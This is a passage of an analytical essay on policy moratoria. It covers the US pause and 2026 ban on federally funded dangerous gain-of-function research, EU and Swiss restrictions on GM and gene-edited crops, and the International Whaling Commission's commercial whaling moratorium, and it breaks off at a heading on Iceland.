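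### Executive Order 14292

The order halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and directed the White House science office to write a new policy within 120 days. It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus. Research counted as dangerous if it sought or achieved at least one of seven listed outcomes and could cause "significant societal consequences".

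NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, as it announced in *Implementation Update* (2025). On June 18, it said it would terminate support for such research by foreign groups in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. All researchers with NIH funding had until June 30 to look for projects that NIH had missed. NIH would consider no requests for exceptions, whereas exemptions had allowed ten projects to continue after the 2014 pause began.

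Staff at NIAID, part of NIH, listed projects that might fall under the definition, then removed those they judged did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the removals inappropriate and described the pause as temporary, pending a final decision on each project. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had overruled the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they considered safe.

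The two accounts largely agree on the facts but differ over who was entitled to decide. The order made that hard to settle because its test of "significant societal consequences" requires judging how likely and how bad the consequences are. The staff had made that judgement themselves, whereas Memoli's approach was to suspend everything that might qualify and leave the judgement to be made under the new policy. This would have delayed researchers by a few months if the policy had arrived on time.

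The deadline passed on September 2, 2025, without a policy. By then the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) had written to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations to protest that NIH had suspended dozens of grants, including some for research "long recognized as essential to public health". Opponents of gain-of-function research were unhappy too. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that the delay was very disappointing. The magazine also reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

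### The policy of July 2026

The White House science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, 2026, and the government released it on July 28, almost eleven months late. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

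- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting useful immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

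The list closely follows the executive order, but the definition is wider in two ways. The order covered research that sought or achieved one of the outcomes, while the new definition also covers research with a substantial risk of achieving one. The outcome on susceptibility is also no longer limited to human populations. A footnote places mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules, under the first outcome.

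The government will no longer fund dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. It may still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes, after a review confirms that the project is not in the forbidden category. Separate provisions forbid funding life sciences research in countries of concern, or with institutions or individuals of concern abroad, and require a risk assessment for other worrying research abroad.

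The policy does not clearly separate forbidden work from reviewable work. It calls an outcome "potential" if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and it calls research dangerous if there is a "substantial risk", but it gives no number for either phrase. A project with a one-in-twenty chance of making a virus more transmissible might be classed as either forbidden or reviewable.

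The review starts when a scientist applies for federal money. The scientist must state in writing whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and the university must certify the answer. If the project might qualify, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund it, the scientist and committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the forbidden category. A single federal review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation, or at most 30 days for emergencies and national security. The policy calls this body an independent third party, although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. The body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their projects raise no concern.

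Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. A scientist whose project unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours, and can face the same penalties for failing to recognise the change. Grant recipients must also agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording allows the government to use the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses from people who obtained money by false statements.

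As with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, the restrictions largely do not apply to privately funded research. Universities that take federal funds must report relevant privately funded work once a year, but the policy only encourages organisations without federal funds to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take a new law. Purely computational research also remains legal unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the plan to monitor AI use in biology without cutting off its funding.

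The suspension continued after the policy was released. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects NIH had flagged would stay paused until agencies had published detailed guidance and the review body was in place. The guidance for universities was due within 120 days, by November 17, though the policy elsewhere gives agencies until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged research as paused and advised its scientists to watch for NIH's instructions.

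### Why permission in 2017 and prohibition in 2026

Who was in charge explains much of this. The agencies that ran the review after 2014 had paid for the disputed flu experiments and thought them valuable. They asked their advisers which studies needed more oversight, which implied that most of the work would continue. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, were both critics of the research. At the signing of the executive order, Bhattacharya said that the research did not protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one.

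COVID-19 had changed the politics by then. Specialists had debated a laboratory-made pandemic as a hypothetical danger before 2020, but many Americans now suspected that they had lived through one, although the virus's origin remained in dispute. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that the issue had always been political and that experts brought public distrust on themselves by treating it as technical. The 2017 framework fits that description, since officials reviewed four projects and told the public little about how they had decided.

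New evidence about the research itself explains less. A GAO report published six months before the ban found its experts evenly divided on the research's practical benefits, and the literature contained no confirmed accident. The policy nevertheless states that the benefits of some of this research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". In Herzog and Parson's terms, the 2014 pause was meant to manage a risk, while the 2025 suspension also served people who had already concluded that the research should stop.

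The executive order called for stronger oversight, audits, more transparency and a clear definition. A stricter permit system could have met these requirements without a ban. A Senate bill would have created such a system by giving an independent board the power to approve or refuse federal money for high-risk research. It had cleared committee by 11 votes to 2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. The administration instead chose what NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first explicit prohibition. The policy sets no condition for lifting the ban, but the White House science office must review it at least every four years, and a later administration could withdraw it.

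The 2017 framework and the 2026 ban also differ less sharply than the policy's title suggests. HHS refused one of the four projects it reviewed under the 2017 framework, and the 2026 policy still allows funding for research that is only potentially dangerous. How much research the ban stops will depend on which projects the new body classifies as dangerous and which as only potentially dangerous.

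### Too broad or too narrow

Scientists who object to the 2025 order and the 2026 policy complain mostly about their broad scope. The outcome on drug resistance, read literally, could cover routine studies of how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and the outcome on hosts could cover the adaptation of a virus to mice. Treatment Action Group and ASM argued that the order covered standard techniques that laboratories had used safely for decades. When the policy came out, ASM (2026) warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon (*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026) that she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

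*Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) reports that, of roughly 20,000 papers with the phrase "gain of function" in their title or abstract, only 15 described experiments that met the federal criteria for the dangerous kind. But most dangerous research does not go by that name, as the rest of the paper's title states. An official who searched grant titles for the phrase would flag thousands of harmless projects and miss most of the risky ones.

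Supporters of a broad definition reply that narrow ones have already failed. A list of named viruses, such as the one in the 2014 pause, leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of, and the 2017 framework could miss a mild pathogen that was becoming dangerous. A definition based on outcomes covers both cases. Supporters also argue that wrongly allowing research can do more harm than wrongly stopping it. Stopping a harmless tuberculosis study does real harm by delaying treatments for people who are already ill, but allowing work on the wrong virus could in the worst case start a pandemic.

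That reply is a better argument for searching broadly at first than for suspending everything the search finds for a long time. The 2014 pause also stopped some work that worried few people, but NIH could let that work resume within months by granting exemptions. In 2025 NIH searched much more broadly, refused all exceptions, and then had to wait for a policy that came almost eleven months late. The new review body could let work that worries few people resume, as exemptions did after 2014, if it sorts projects quickly and by a standard that scientists can predict. Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, told Reardon that the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it.

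## Genetically modified crops in the European Union and Switzerland

Genetically modified (GM) crops reached farms in the 1990s. Breeders insert a gene into a crop, often from a bacterium, so that, for example, maize produces its own insecticide or soya survives a weedkiller. American farmers took up GM crops quickly. Today almost no farmers in the European Union outside Spain grow them, and none in Switzerland do. In the EU, a handful of governments stopped approvals without passing a law, and member states later gained the right to refuse crops that the EU had approved. In Switzerland, voters adopted a five-year pause in 2005, and parliament has extended it five times.

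### Five governments stop approvals

Under EU rules, a company needed approval for each GM crop before anyone could sell or plant it. The company applied in one member state, and if no other state objected, the approval covered the whole EU. Objections soon became routine. When a state objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national officials. The draft needed 62 of 87 weighted votes to pass, so governments with 26 votes could block it.

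The EU's last GM crop approvals of the 1990s came in 1998. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, who together had 30 votes in the Council, declared that they would hold up new approvals until the Commission proposed rules for labelling GM products and tracing them from field to shop.

A blocking minority of states could not legally stop an approval on its own. When the committee could not agree, the draft went to the ministers, and if they reached no decision within three months, the Commission had to adopt it. Instead, the Commission largely stopped moving applications forward. The pause therefore also depended on the Commission's unwillingness to overrule those states. It was a de facto moratorium, like the American one on funding for in vitro fertilisation research, but the governments behind it had announced what they were waiting for.

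On September 22, 2003, the EU adopted one regulation on GM food and feed and another on labelling and traceability. Since then, even oil pressed from GM rapeseed has had to carry a label (Friends of the Earth Europe, 2025). In May 2004 the Commission approved Bt-11 sweet maize, an insect-resistant variety, for sale as food. The ministers had again failed to agree, but this time the Commission used its power to decide.

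So the five governments' condition for lifting the moratorium was met, and approvals resumed within the year, though mainly for imports. Over the following decade the Commission approved only one GM crop for cultivation in the EU, a potato grown for industrial starch, and a court annulled that approval in 2013.

### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They mainly challenged the EU's halt in approvals, but also challenged bans that some member states had imposed on products the EU had already approved. The EU denied that there was a moratorium on approvals.

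The panel that heard the case disagreed and found a general de facto moratorium, according to the WTO summary reproduced in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). The panel dated it between June 1999, when the five governments made their declaration, and August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. The complainants had dated the start to October 1998. The panel held that the moratorium had caused "undue delays", which breached the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, and it found such delays for 24 of the 27 individual products in dispute. It also ruled against all the national bans at issue because the states had not based them on proper risk assessments.

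The WTO panel's ruling was narrower than is often assumed. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* points out that the panel did not treat the moratorium as a health measure in its own right. The panel found that the EU had breached its obligations by failing to finish the approval procedures, and it rejected most of the other claims. *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a briefing from the Oakland Institute, a campaigning group, concludes that a moratorium on GM crops could still be lawful in some circumstances. That seems consistent with the findings, since a government that assesses a crop and refuses it has finished the procedure. The EU was also in the awkward position of defending the reasons for a pause while denying that there was one.

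The complaint probably did not end the pause. The Commission had proposed the labelling and traceability rules in 2001, two years before the complaint, and approvals resumed two years before the panel reported. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, noted at the time that the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium because approvals had already resumed. The threat of a ruling may still have encouraged the Commission to approve the sweet maize once the labelling rules were in place.

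### A right to refuse approved crops

After 2004, governments remained too divided to reach a decision. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed approving an insect-resistant maize for cultivation and five supported it, but the 19 did not have enough weighted votes to reject it. The decision was then supposed to fall to the Commission, which was reluctant to make it against such opposition.

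Directive 2015/412, which the EU adopted in March 2015, was meant to break this deadlock. The EU would continue to judge whether a crop was safe, and each state would decide whether its farmers could plant it. The procedure works like this:

1. A company applies for approval to grow a crop, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks for the whole EU.
2. Up to 45 days after receiving that assessment, a member state may demand that the approval leave out all or part of its territory. It does not have to give a reason.
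3. The company has 30 days to respond. Unless it insists on its original application, the approval excludes that territory.
4. If the company does insist, or the state made no demand in time, the state may still pass a ban of its own. It now needs a compelling ground, such as environmental or farm policy, town planning, land use, social and economic effects, or keeping GM material out of other products. It may also cite public policy, but only together with another ground. None of these grounds may contradict EFSA's assessment of the environmental risk.
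5. The state sends its draft ban to the Commission and waits 75 days, during which farmers may not plant the crop. The Commission can comment but has no veto.

A state that has opted out can later ask to be included again. The right to opt out covers only cultivation. The Commission proposed a similar right for GM food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected it in October 2015, partly because governments could hardly enforce national bans on goods that cross the EU's internal borders unchecked.

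For crops that the EU had already approved or was still considering, states had until October 3, 2015 to request exclusions. Seventeen states asked to exclude their whole territory, as did four regions: Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom, which was then still a member. No company insisted on its original application, so no government had to defend its reasons. In 2025, Friends of the Earth Europe still counted 17 states with bans, and only one GM crop in cultivation, an insect-resistant maize grown in Spain. By then the EU had authorised 74 GM varieties for import.

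The directive let member states opt out of an EU permission to grow a GM crop. Nine of the 28 states did not opt out in 2015, but this did not bring GM crops to all nine, because their farmers also had to want the only crop on offer. The directive's designers hoped that governments that could ban a crop at home would stop opposing its approval for the rest of the EU, but the deadlock continued. Ten years later, the EU had approved no further GM crops for cultivation, so the opt-out had little to apply to.

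### Gene editing falls under the old rules

The EU wrote its GM legislation in 2001, when genetic modification usually meant adding a gene from an unrelated species. Newer methods, which EU law calls new genomic techniques, can alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot. The best known is CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts the DNA at that spot. Breeders can also use these techniques to add DNA from a plant that the crop could have crossed with anyway.

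In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the 2001 legislation on genetically modified organisms. Plants that breeders have long produced by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants remained exempt. A gene-edited variety with one deliberate change therefore needed full approval, even though the exempt varieties could have thousands of random changes.

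Gene-edited plants could in principle be approved, but the law required applicants to supply a laboratory test that would identify their product. No such test exists for a CRISPR mutation that could also have arisen by chance. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), an essay by two legal scholars who largely support the new rules, describes the result as a "de facto regulatory limbo" in which authorisation was impossible. The pause was an unintended effect of a requirement that legislators had written with other plants in mind.

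National governments then asked the Commission for a study, which concluded in 2021 that the GM rules did not suit these plants. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed on a text in December 2025, after a long dispute about patents and labels. The European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026/1388) on June 17, 2026. According to the European Commission, it came into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants stay under the old rules.

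### What the 2026 regulation frees

The regulation carves out part of what the GM rules cover and divides edited plants into two categories. A plant belongs in category 1 if it could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To decide this, officials compare its DNA with a list of limits:

- The breeder may delete a stretch of DNA of any length, but may insert or substitute no more than 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, at any one place.
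- No stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain more than three such changes.
- DNA from a plant that the crop could cross with may be of any length, so long as it does not interrupt one of the crop's own genes. An interruption is acceptable if the resulting sequence already exists among plants available to breeders.
- The whole plant may have at most 20 changes for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six copies and barley has two, so wheat may have three times as many.

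A plant edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change. Wheat made resistant to mildew by deleting part of a gene that the fungus exploits qualifies for category 1, but wheat edited by a single DNA letter to survive a weedkiller goes into category 2, as does any other edited plant that fails the test. The regulation does not cover plants with genes from unrelated species, or genetically modified animals and microbes, all of which remain under the old GM rules.

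| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Genes from unrelated species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before sale | A check against the list of limits | Risk assessment and approval | Risk assessment and approval |
| GM label on food | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" | GM label | GM label |
| Use in organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| May a state keep it out of its fields? | No | Yes | Yes |

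The check for category 1 is quick. A breeder who wants to run a field trial applies to the authorities of one member state, which have 30 working days to report. The Commission and the other states then have 20 days to object, but only on the grounds that the plant does not meet the category 1 conditions. If nobody objects, the decision follows within ten working days. A breeder who wants to market a plant without a European field trial applies to EFSA instead, and the Commission decides. Neither route includes a risk assessment. Once a plant has passed, varieties bred from it by ordinary crossing need no further check.

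Category 2 plants face lighter rules than before. Officials can tailor the risk assessment to the plant and waive environmental monitoring if the developer justifies the waiver, and an approval normally becomes permanent at its first renewal. If a test to identify the plant is not feasible, the developer may explain why instead of supplying one, which removes the obstacle that had kept edited plants off the market. Useful traits such as drought tolerance, but not herbicide tolerance, qualify for a faster assessment.

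The last row of the table shows a large change for the member states. Category 1 plants were previously under a pause that nobody in the EU could escape in practice. GM rules no longer apply to these plants, so neither does the 2015 right of refusal. Governments may take measures to keep them out of organic crops, and the preamble mentions Mediterranean islands as places that might need such measures, but governments may not ban cultivation. Austria and Hungary, which excluded GM crops from their entire territory in 2015, will have to let their farmers plant category 1 varieties from July 2028.

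### The case for the carve-out and the case against it

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU argue that category 1 plants pose risks comparable to those of conventional plants and so should be treated the same way. They add that laboratories often cannot tell the two apart, which makes separate rules hard to enforce. They also expect benefits, including crops that resist disease and drought or use less water and fertiliser. Verfassungsblog gives the examples of potatoes that resist late blight and apples that resist scab. Farmers now spray both crops heavily with fungicide.

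Farm and seed organisations made much the same case. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and agricultural cooperatives, called the vote a "landmark decision" (Agriland, *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*). A coalition of 30 groups from across the food industry also welcomed it in a statement (Euroseeds, *Coalition of 30 agri-food organisations welcomes adoption of EU NGT Regulation*, 2026).

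Critics objected most strongly to the loss of labels. In *NGT regulation is a real threat to consumer protection* (2026), the European consumer group SAFE regretted that Parliament had rejected amendments requiring labels, traceability and detection methods. SAFE's deputy director told AgNavigator in *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) that the regulation would create a category of "invisible and undetectable" plants. VLOG, the association behind Germany's non-GM food seal, warned in *New EU rules* (2026) that shoppers would have to rely on voluntary seals and organic certification.

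The supporters' argument that nobody could enforce a label that laboratories cannot check is weaker than it looks, because organic labels already rest mostly on records and inspections. The regulation also requires labels on category 1 seed and a public database of approved plants, so records exist as far as the farm, and legislators chose not to extend them to food sold in shops. Cheating would still be harder to catch than with older GM crops, particularly in imports from countries that keep no such records.

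Waiting for a better test to identify edited plants would not have helped much. Verfassungsblog discusses the idea of delaying the change until such a test exists, perhaps one based on an enormous database of DNA from seed samples. Plant DNA mutates all the time, so even that might never distinguish deliberate edits from accidental mutations. A pause that depended on such a test could have lasted indefinitely.

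IFOAM Organics Europe, the organic sector's main association, called the new rules a step backwards for safety and freedom of choice in a statement reproduced in GMWatch's *More reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* (2026). But it took credit for two safeguards, the seed labels and the continued ban on edited plants in organic farming. Farmers are not penalised under that ban for accidental or technically unavoidable traces. The association was more worried about patents. In 2024 the Parliament had wanted to ban patents on edited plants, but the final text allows them and relies on disclosure, a voluntary code of conduct and later reviews to protect small breeders.

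On safety, the campaign group Testbiotech said in the same collection that the limits had no scientific justification and would exempt about 90 per cent of edited plants from important GM rules. A Verfassungsblog post supporting the regulation concedes that the distinctions rest on "a thin scientific basis", but argues that edited plants have been regulated too heavily. The number of altered DNA letters is a poor guide to a plant's effects on the environment or on those who eat it. Legislators partly acknowledged this when they excluded herbicide-tolerant plants from the exemption, since the preamble says that the dangers of herbicide tolerance arise whatever the breeding technique. The limits are better understood as a rule that officials can apply quickly and that a majority could accept.

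Verfassungsblog also cites a 1992 letter from a European consumers' association to the Commission, which said that particular kinds of GM product could later get a faster procedure once officials had experience of assessing them. It concludes that the time for this has come. Officials have assessed conventional GM crops for decades without identifying new hazards. However, the association had accepted a faster assessment, whereas category 1 plants will not be assessed at all.

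The effect of these changes on farms is uncertain. In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), Friends of the Earth Europe said that edited crops had largely disappointed outside Europe and would not be ready for market for some years. Verfassungsblog expects products in "five or fifteen years". The rules are also unfinished. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the detailed requirements for early 2028, a few months before breeders can start submitting applications.

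### Switzerland votes for a five-year pause

Switzerland, which is not an EU member, adopted its moratorium more openly, by popular vote. On November 27, 2005, about 56 per cent of voters, with a majority in every canton, approved an initiative to keep Swiss farming free of genetic engineering for five years. The government and a majority in parliament had opposed it.

Switzerland's pause covers commercial cultivation but not field trials or the sale of GM products as food and feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety. Switzerland has authorised one GM soya and three GM maize strains for import. The exemption for trials allowed researchers to collect evidence on GM crops in Swiss fields while farmers could not grow them.

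The Swiss government soon ordered National Research Programme 59, which had a budget of 12 million francs and about 30 projects, to study the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. Some of its researchers grew mildew-resistant GM wheat outdoors, and in 2008 masked intruders destroyed part of one trial near Zurich. As the pause neared its original expiry date, parliament extended it by three years so that the programme could finish.

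The programme's researchers reported in August 2012 that they had found no health or environmental hazards specific to genetic engineering. They concluded that damage to the environment depended on how people farmed, whether or not the crops were genetically modified. They judged that GM and conventional crops could grow in the same country if farmers kept them apart, though this would be costly where fields are small. They also found that the GM crops then available offered Swiss farmers little financial advantage.

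A few months later, parliament voted to extend the pause again. By law, the pause had always been set to end on a date, so no research finding could end it automatically. More importantly, safety had been only one of the reasons for it. Many farmers saw freedom from genetic engineering as a selling point for expensive Swiss food, and most consumers did not want GM products. The researchers' conclusion that farmers would gain little also gave parliament no pressing reason to let the crops in, and supporters of the pause could cite it just as supporters of GM crops could cite the safety findings.

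### Five renewals, with changing reasons

| Parliament's decision | New end date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | To wait for the research programme |
| 2012–13 | End of 2017 | Reluctant consumers, little benefit to farmers, no rules for keeping crops apart |
| 2017 | End of 2021 | The same doubts, and continuing disagreement about such rules |
| 2021–22 | End of 2025 | To work out how to treat gene-edited plants |
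| June 2025 | End of 2030 | To finish a law on gene-edited plants |

In 2010, the Swiss parliament was waiting for evidence about GM crops, but since then it has mostly been waiting for legislation. Before the 2017 renewal, the government proposed rules for growing GM and conventional crops side by side, with special zones where farmers could plant GM crops. Parliament extended the moratorium but rejected the rules. When the next expiry date approached, there was still nothing ready to replace the moratorium.

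Gene editing changed the debate over the Swiss pause. The Swiss government, like the EU's court, had decided that edited plants count as genetically modified, so the pause covered them. In 2021 the two chambers of parliament disagreed about whether it should still cover edited plants without foreign DNA. *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*, from naturalsciences.ch, reports that they eventually extended the pause and told the government to draft risk-based rules for edited plants. Supporters of an exemption got only a promise of a later one.

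The Swiss government published a draft Breeding Technologies Act for consultation in spring 2025. The draft uses the EU's criteria for recognising an edited plant but puts all such plants in one category. Each would need an environmental risk assessment, carried out in Switzerland or abroad, and consumers would have to be able to identify the products. The moratorium was due to expire at the end of 2025, well before parliament could pass the act, so in June 2025 parliament extended it to the end of 2030.

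The requirement that consumers be able to recognise the products may be hard to enforce for imports from the EU. From 2028 Swiss shops could import unlabelled bread made from category 1 wheat, and laboratory tests might not identify the wheat. Importers could ask for records going back to the seed, but the EU does not require millers or bakers to keep them. In June 2026 the Swiss government was still working on the act. Campaigners had also submitted a popular initiative partly about genetic engineering in farming, but it appeared to have too few valid signatures.

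### Carving out a category or renewing the date

The Swiss pause had an expiry date, but its supporters had enough votes to renew it five times. Renewal is easy because parliament only has to change a year in a law, whereas letting the pause lapse looks like a vote for GM crops, which few consumers want and which have no settled rules for being grown alongside other crops. The expiry date forced politicians to reopen the subject every few years, which no EU procedure had done. Unlike the threat of a ban in Cambridge, Massachusetts, it did not force anyone to write replacement rules, because parliament could choose another date.

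Letting the Swiss pause lapse would have changed less than the debates suggested. GM crops would still have needed case-by-case approval under the Gene Technology Act, a process that naturalsciences.ch describes as complex and divided into three stages. A developer that expected few Swiss customers might never have applied. Switzerland could have gone years without GM crops even after the pause ended, much as happened in most of the EU.

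The EU's exemption took longer to arrange than any Swiss renewal. Eight years passed between the court ruling and the regulation, and farmers will wait two more to use it. Legislators had to agree on the exemption's exact limits, and they still face the objection that the 20-nucleotide limit is arbitrary. But the rule they agreed on has no expiry date, so breeders can base a decade of work on it. The Commission may also change the limits without a new law as scientific knowledge advances, unless the Parliament or the national governments object.

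Exempting edited plants from the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops could make the remaining restrictions last longer. According to the regulation's preamble, there is no sign that the rules for plants with genes from unrelated species need to change, and seed companies that can sell edited plants have less reason to fight those rules. Switzerland's moratorium still covers both kinds, so it holds up a mildew-resistant wheat with a small deletion as well as maize with a bacterial gene, although many people object only to the maize. The American suspension of pathogen research in 2025 had the same drawback of holding up less disputed work along with the rest.

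The two routes also treat dissenting members differently. Swiss cantons cannot opt out of the federal pause. Since 2015, EU states have been able to refuse GM crops, but the carve-out removes that right for the edited plants most likely to reach the market. Governments that want to keep the right have two years to prepare for its loss, and IFOAM's members will depend on seed labels to keep the plants out of their fields. In the summer of 2026, neither Austrian nor Swiss farmers could plant gene-edited wheat. From July 2028, Austrian farmers may buy any category 1 variety on the market, while Swiss farmers must wait for the new act or the end of 2030, unless parliament changes the date again.

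## Commercial whaling: a worldwide pause that members could refuse

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero. The zero limit took effect with the 1985/86 season and is still in force. Commission members have the right to refuse such a pause, whereas European Union member states have been able since 2015 to refuse an EU permission to grow a crop. The four decades since the whaling pause began show which members opted out and how that affected the pause.

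### The vote of 1982

Fifteen whaling nations created the Commission in 1946 to conserve whales so that the industry could go on hunting them. An annex to their treaty, called the Schedule, contains the rules on catches, and changing it takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Herzog and Parson report that through the 1960s the Commission ignored the advice of its Scientific Committee and set catch limits too high, and whale numbers fell.

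In 1975 the International Whaling Commission adopted a stricter policy, and its formula is still in the Commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019). For each stock (the whales of one species in one area), scientists estimated the largest catch that the whales could replace every year, and the stock size that would support it. If the stock was that large, whalers could take up to 90 per cent of that catch. For every 1 per cent by which the stock fell short, the limit dropped by a tenth of that maximum. A stock able to yield 1,000 whales a year had a limit of 900 when it was large enough, 540 when it was 4 per cent too small, and zero when it was 10 per cent too small. Nobody could count whales that precisely, so a modest error could turn a large quota into none, or the reverse. According to the Commission's *History and Purpose*, members agreed to the pause because of such uncertainties.

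Many of them had other reasons too. A United Nations conference had recommended a ten-year moratorium in 1972, amid campaigns to save the whales, and countries opposed to whaling then joined the Commission. By 1982 it had 37 members. They adopted the zero limit by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the proposal won 78 per cent of the vote. It would have failed if two of the abstainers had voted against it.

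Whalers got three years' notice of the pause. At a hearing in the U.S. Congress (1982), a speaker said that the decision would in effect end all commercial whaling, "a goal long sought" by the United States. The speaker added that the victory had a downside, because the meeting had repeatedly overturned, in its closing hours, a committee's recommendations for low quotas until the pause began. The pause covered only commercial whaling. Indigenous communities in places such as Greenland and Alaska could still hunt whales for their own needs, and governments could still permit hunting for research.

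### Ninety days to object

A government that objects to a change in the Schedule within 90 days of being notified of it is exempt from that change. If one government objects, the others get more time to do so. A member that does nothing has to comply, so the zero limit was a default pause. A member that missed the brief objection period, or later withdrew its objection, could not simply object later.

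Critics say this procedure makes the International Whaling Commission "toothless". The Commission replies that governments would probably never have signed the treaty without the procedure, and that an unhappy government could always have left.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the zero limit. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. Russia inherited the Soviet objection and has kept it, but no longer hunts whales commercially, according to Fitzmaurice and Rydberg.

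### Norway keeps its objection

Norway has never withdrawn its objection. It filed a second objection when the Commission classed north-east Atlantic minke whales as a protected stock, a classification that would have stopped the hunt even without the zero limit.

These objections gave Norway a legal right to continue whaling, but other countries could still penalize it for doing so. Norwegian whalers killed 752 minke whales in 1986 and 1987, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. The government then suspended the commercial hunt under threat of sanctions and allowed only small hunts for research. It reopened the commercial hunt in 1993. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, puts the average catch before the pause at 2,000 minke whales a year and the catch in 1993 at 157.

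### Japan gives up its objection

The same kind of pressure made Japan give up its objection. American law required the government to cut a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half if officials certified that the country was undermining the Commission. Japan's fish catch there was worth far more than its whaling. In 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would withdraw its objection and the United States would not certify Japan. Conservation groups sued to force the quota cut anyway, and lost by five votes to four in the Supreme Court in 1986. Japan withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. By then the United States was reserving the fish in its waters for American boats, so Japan soon lost its fishing there as well.

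Japan turned to the exception for research. The 1946 treaty lets each government decide how many whales its scientists may kill and requires it to use the carcasses where practical, so Japan sold the meat. It killed thousands of whales this way, many of them in the Antarctic.

Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice, which ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4 in March 2014. The court accepted that the programme involved scientific research in a broad sense, but found that its design was not reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had not properly studied whether it could use non-lethal methods. It had set yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. It killed no humpbacks, very few fin whales and far fewer minkes than planned, but did not change the programme's aims. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan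 could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on them. The court ordered Japan to revoke the programme's permits.

The ruling ended one programme but left the research exception in place. Japan skipped one season of Antarctic whaling, then returned with a new plan to take 333 minke whales a year. In 2016 the Commission declared that governments would need its approval for research hunts, but it could not enforce this, as The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* pointed out.

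In 2018 Japan asked the Commission to allow commercial catches of abundant species and to make it easier to change the Schedule. Members rejected the plan 41 to 27, and Japan left the Commission on June 30, 2019. Its foreign ministry said, in a statement quoted by Fitzmaurice and Rydberg, that Japan would whale commercially in its own waters and stop whaling in the Antarctic. Leaving freed Japan from the zero limit and ended the Antarctic hunt, which had caused most of the protest.

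### Iceland leaves and comes back

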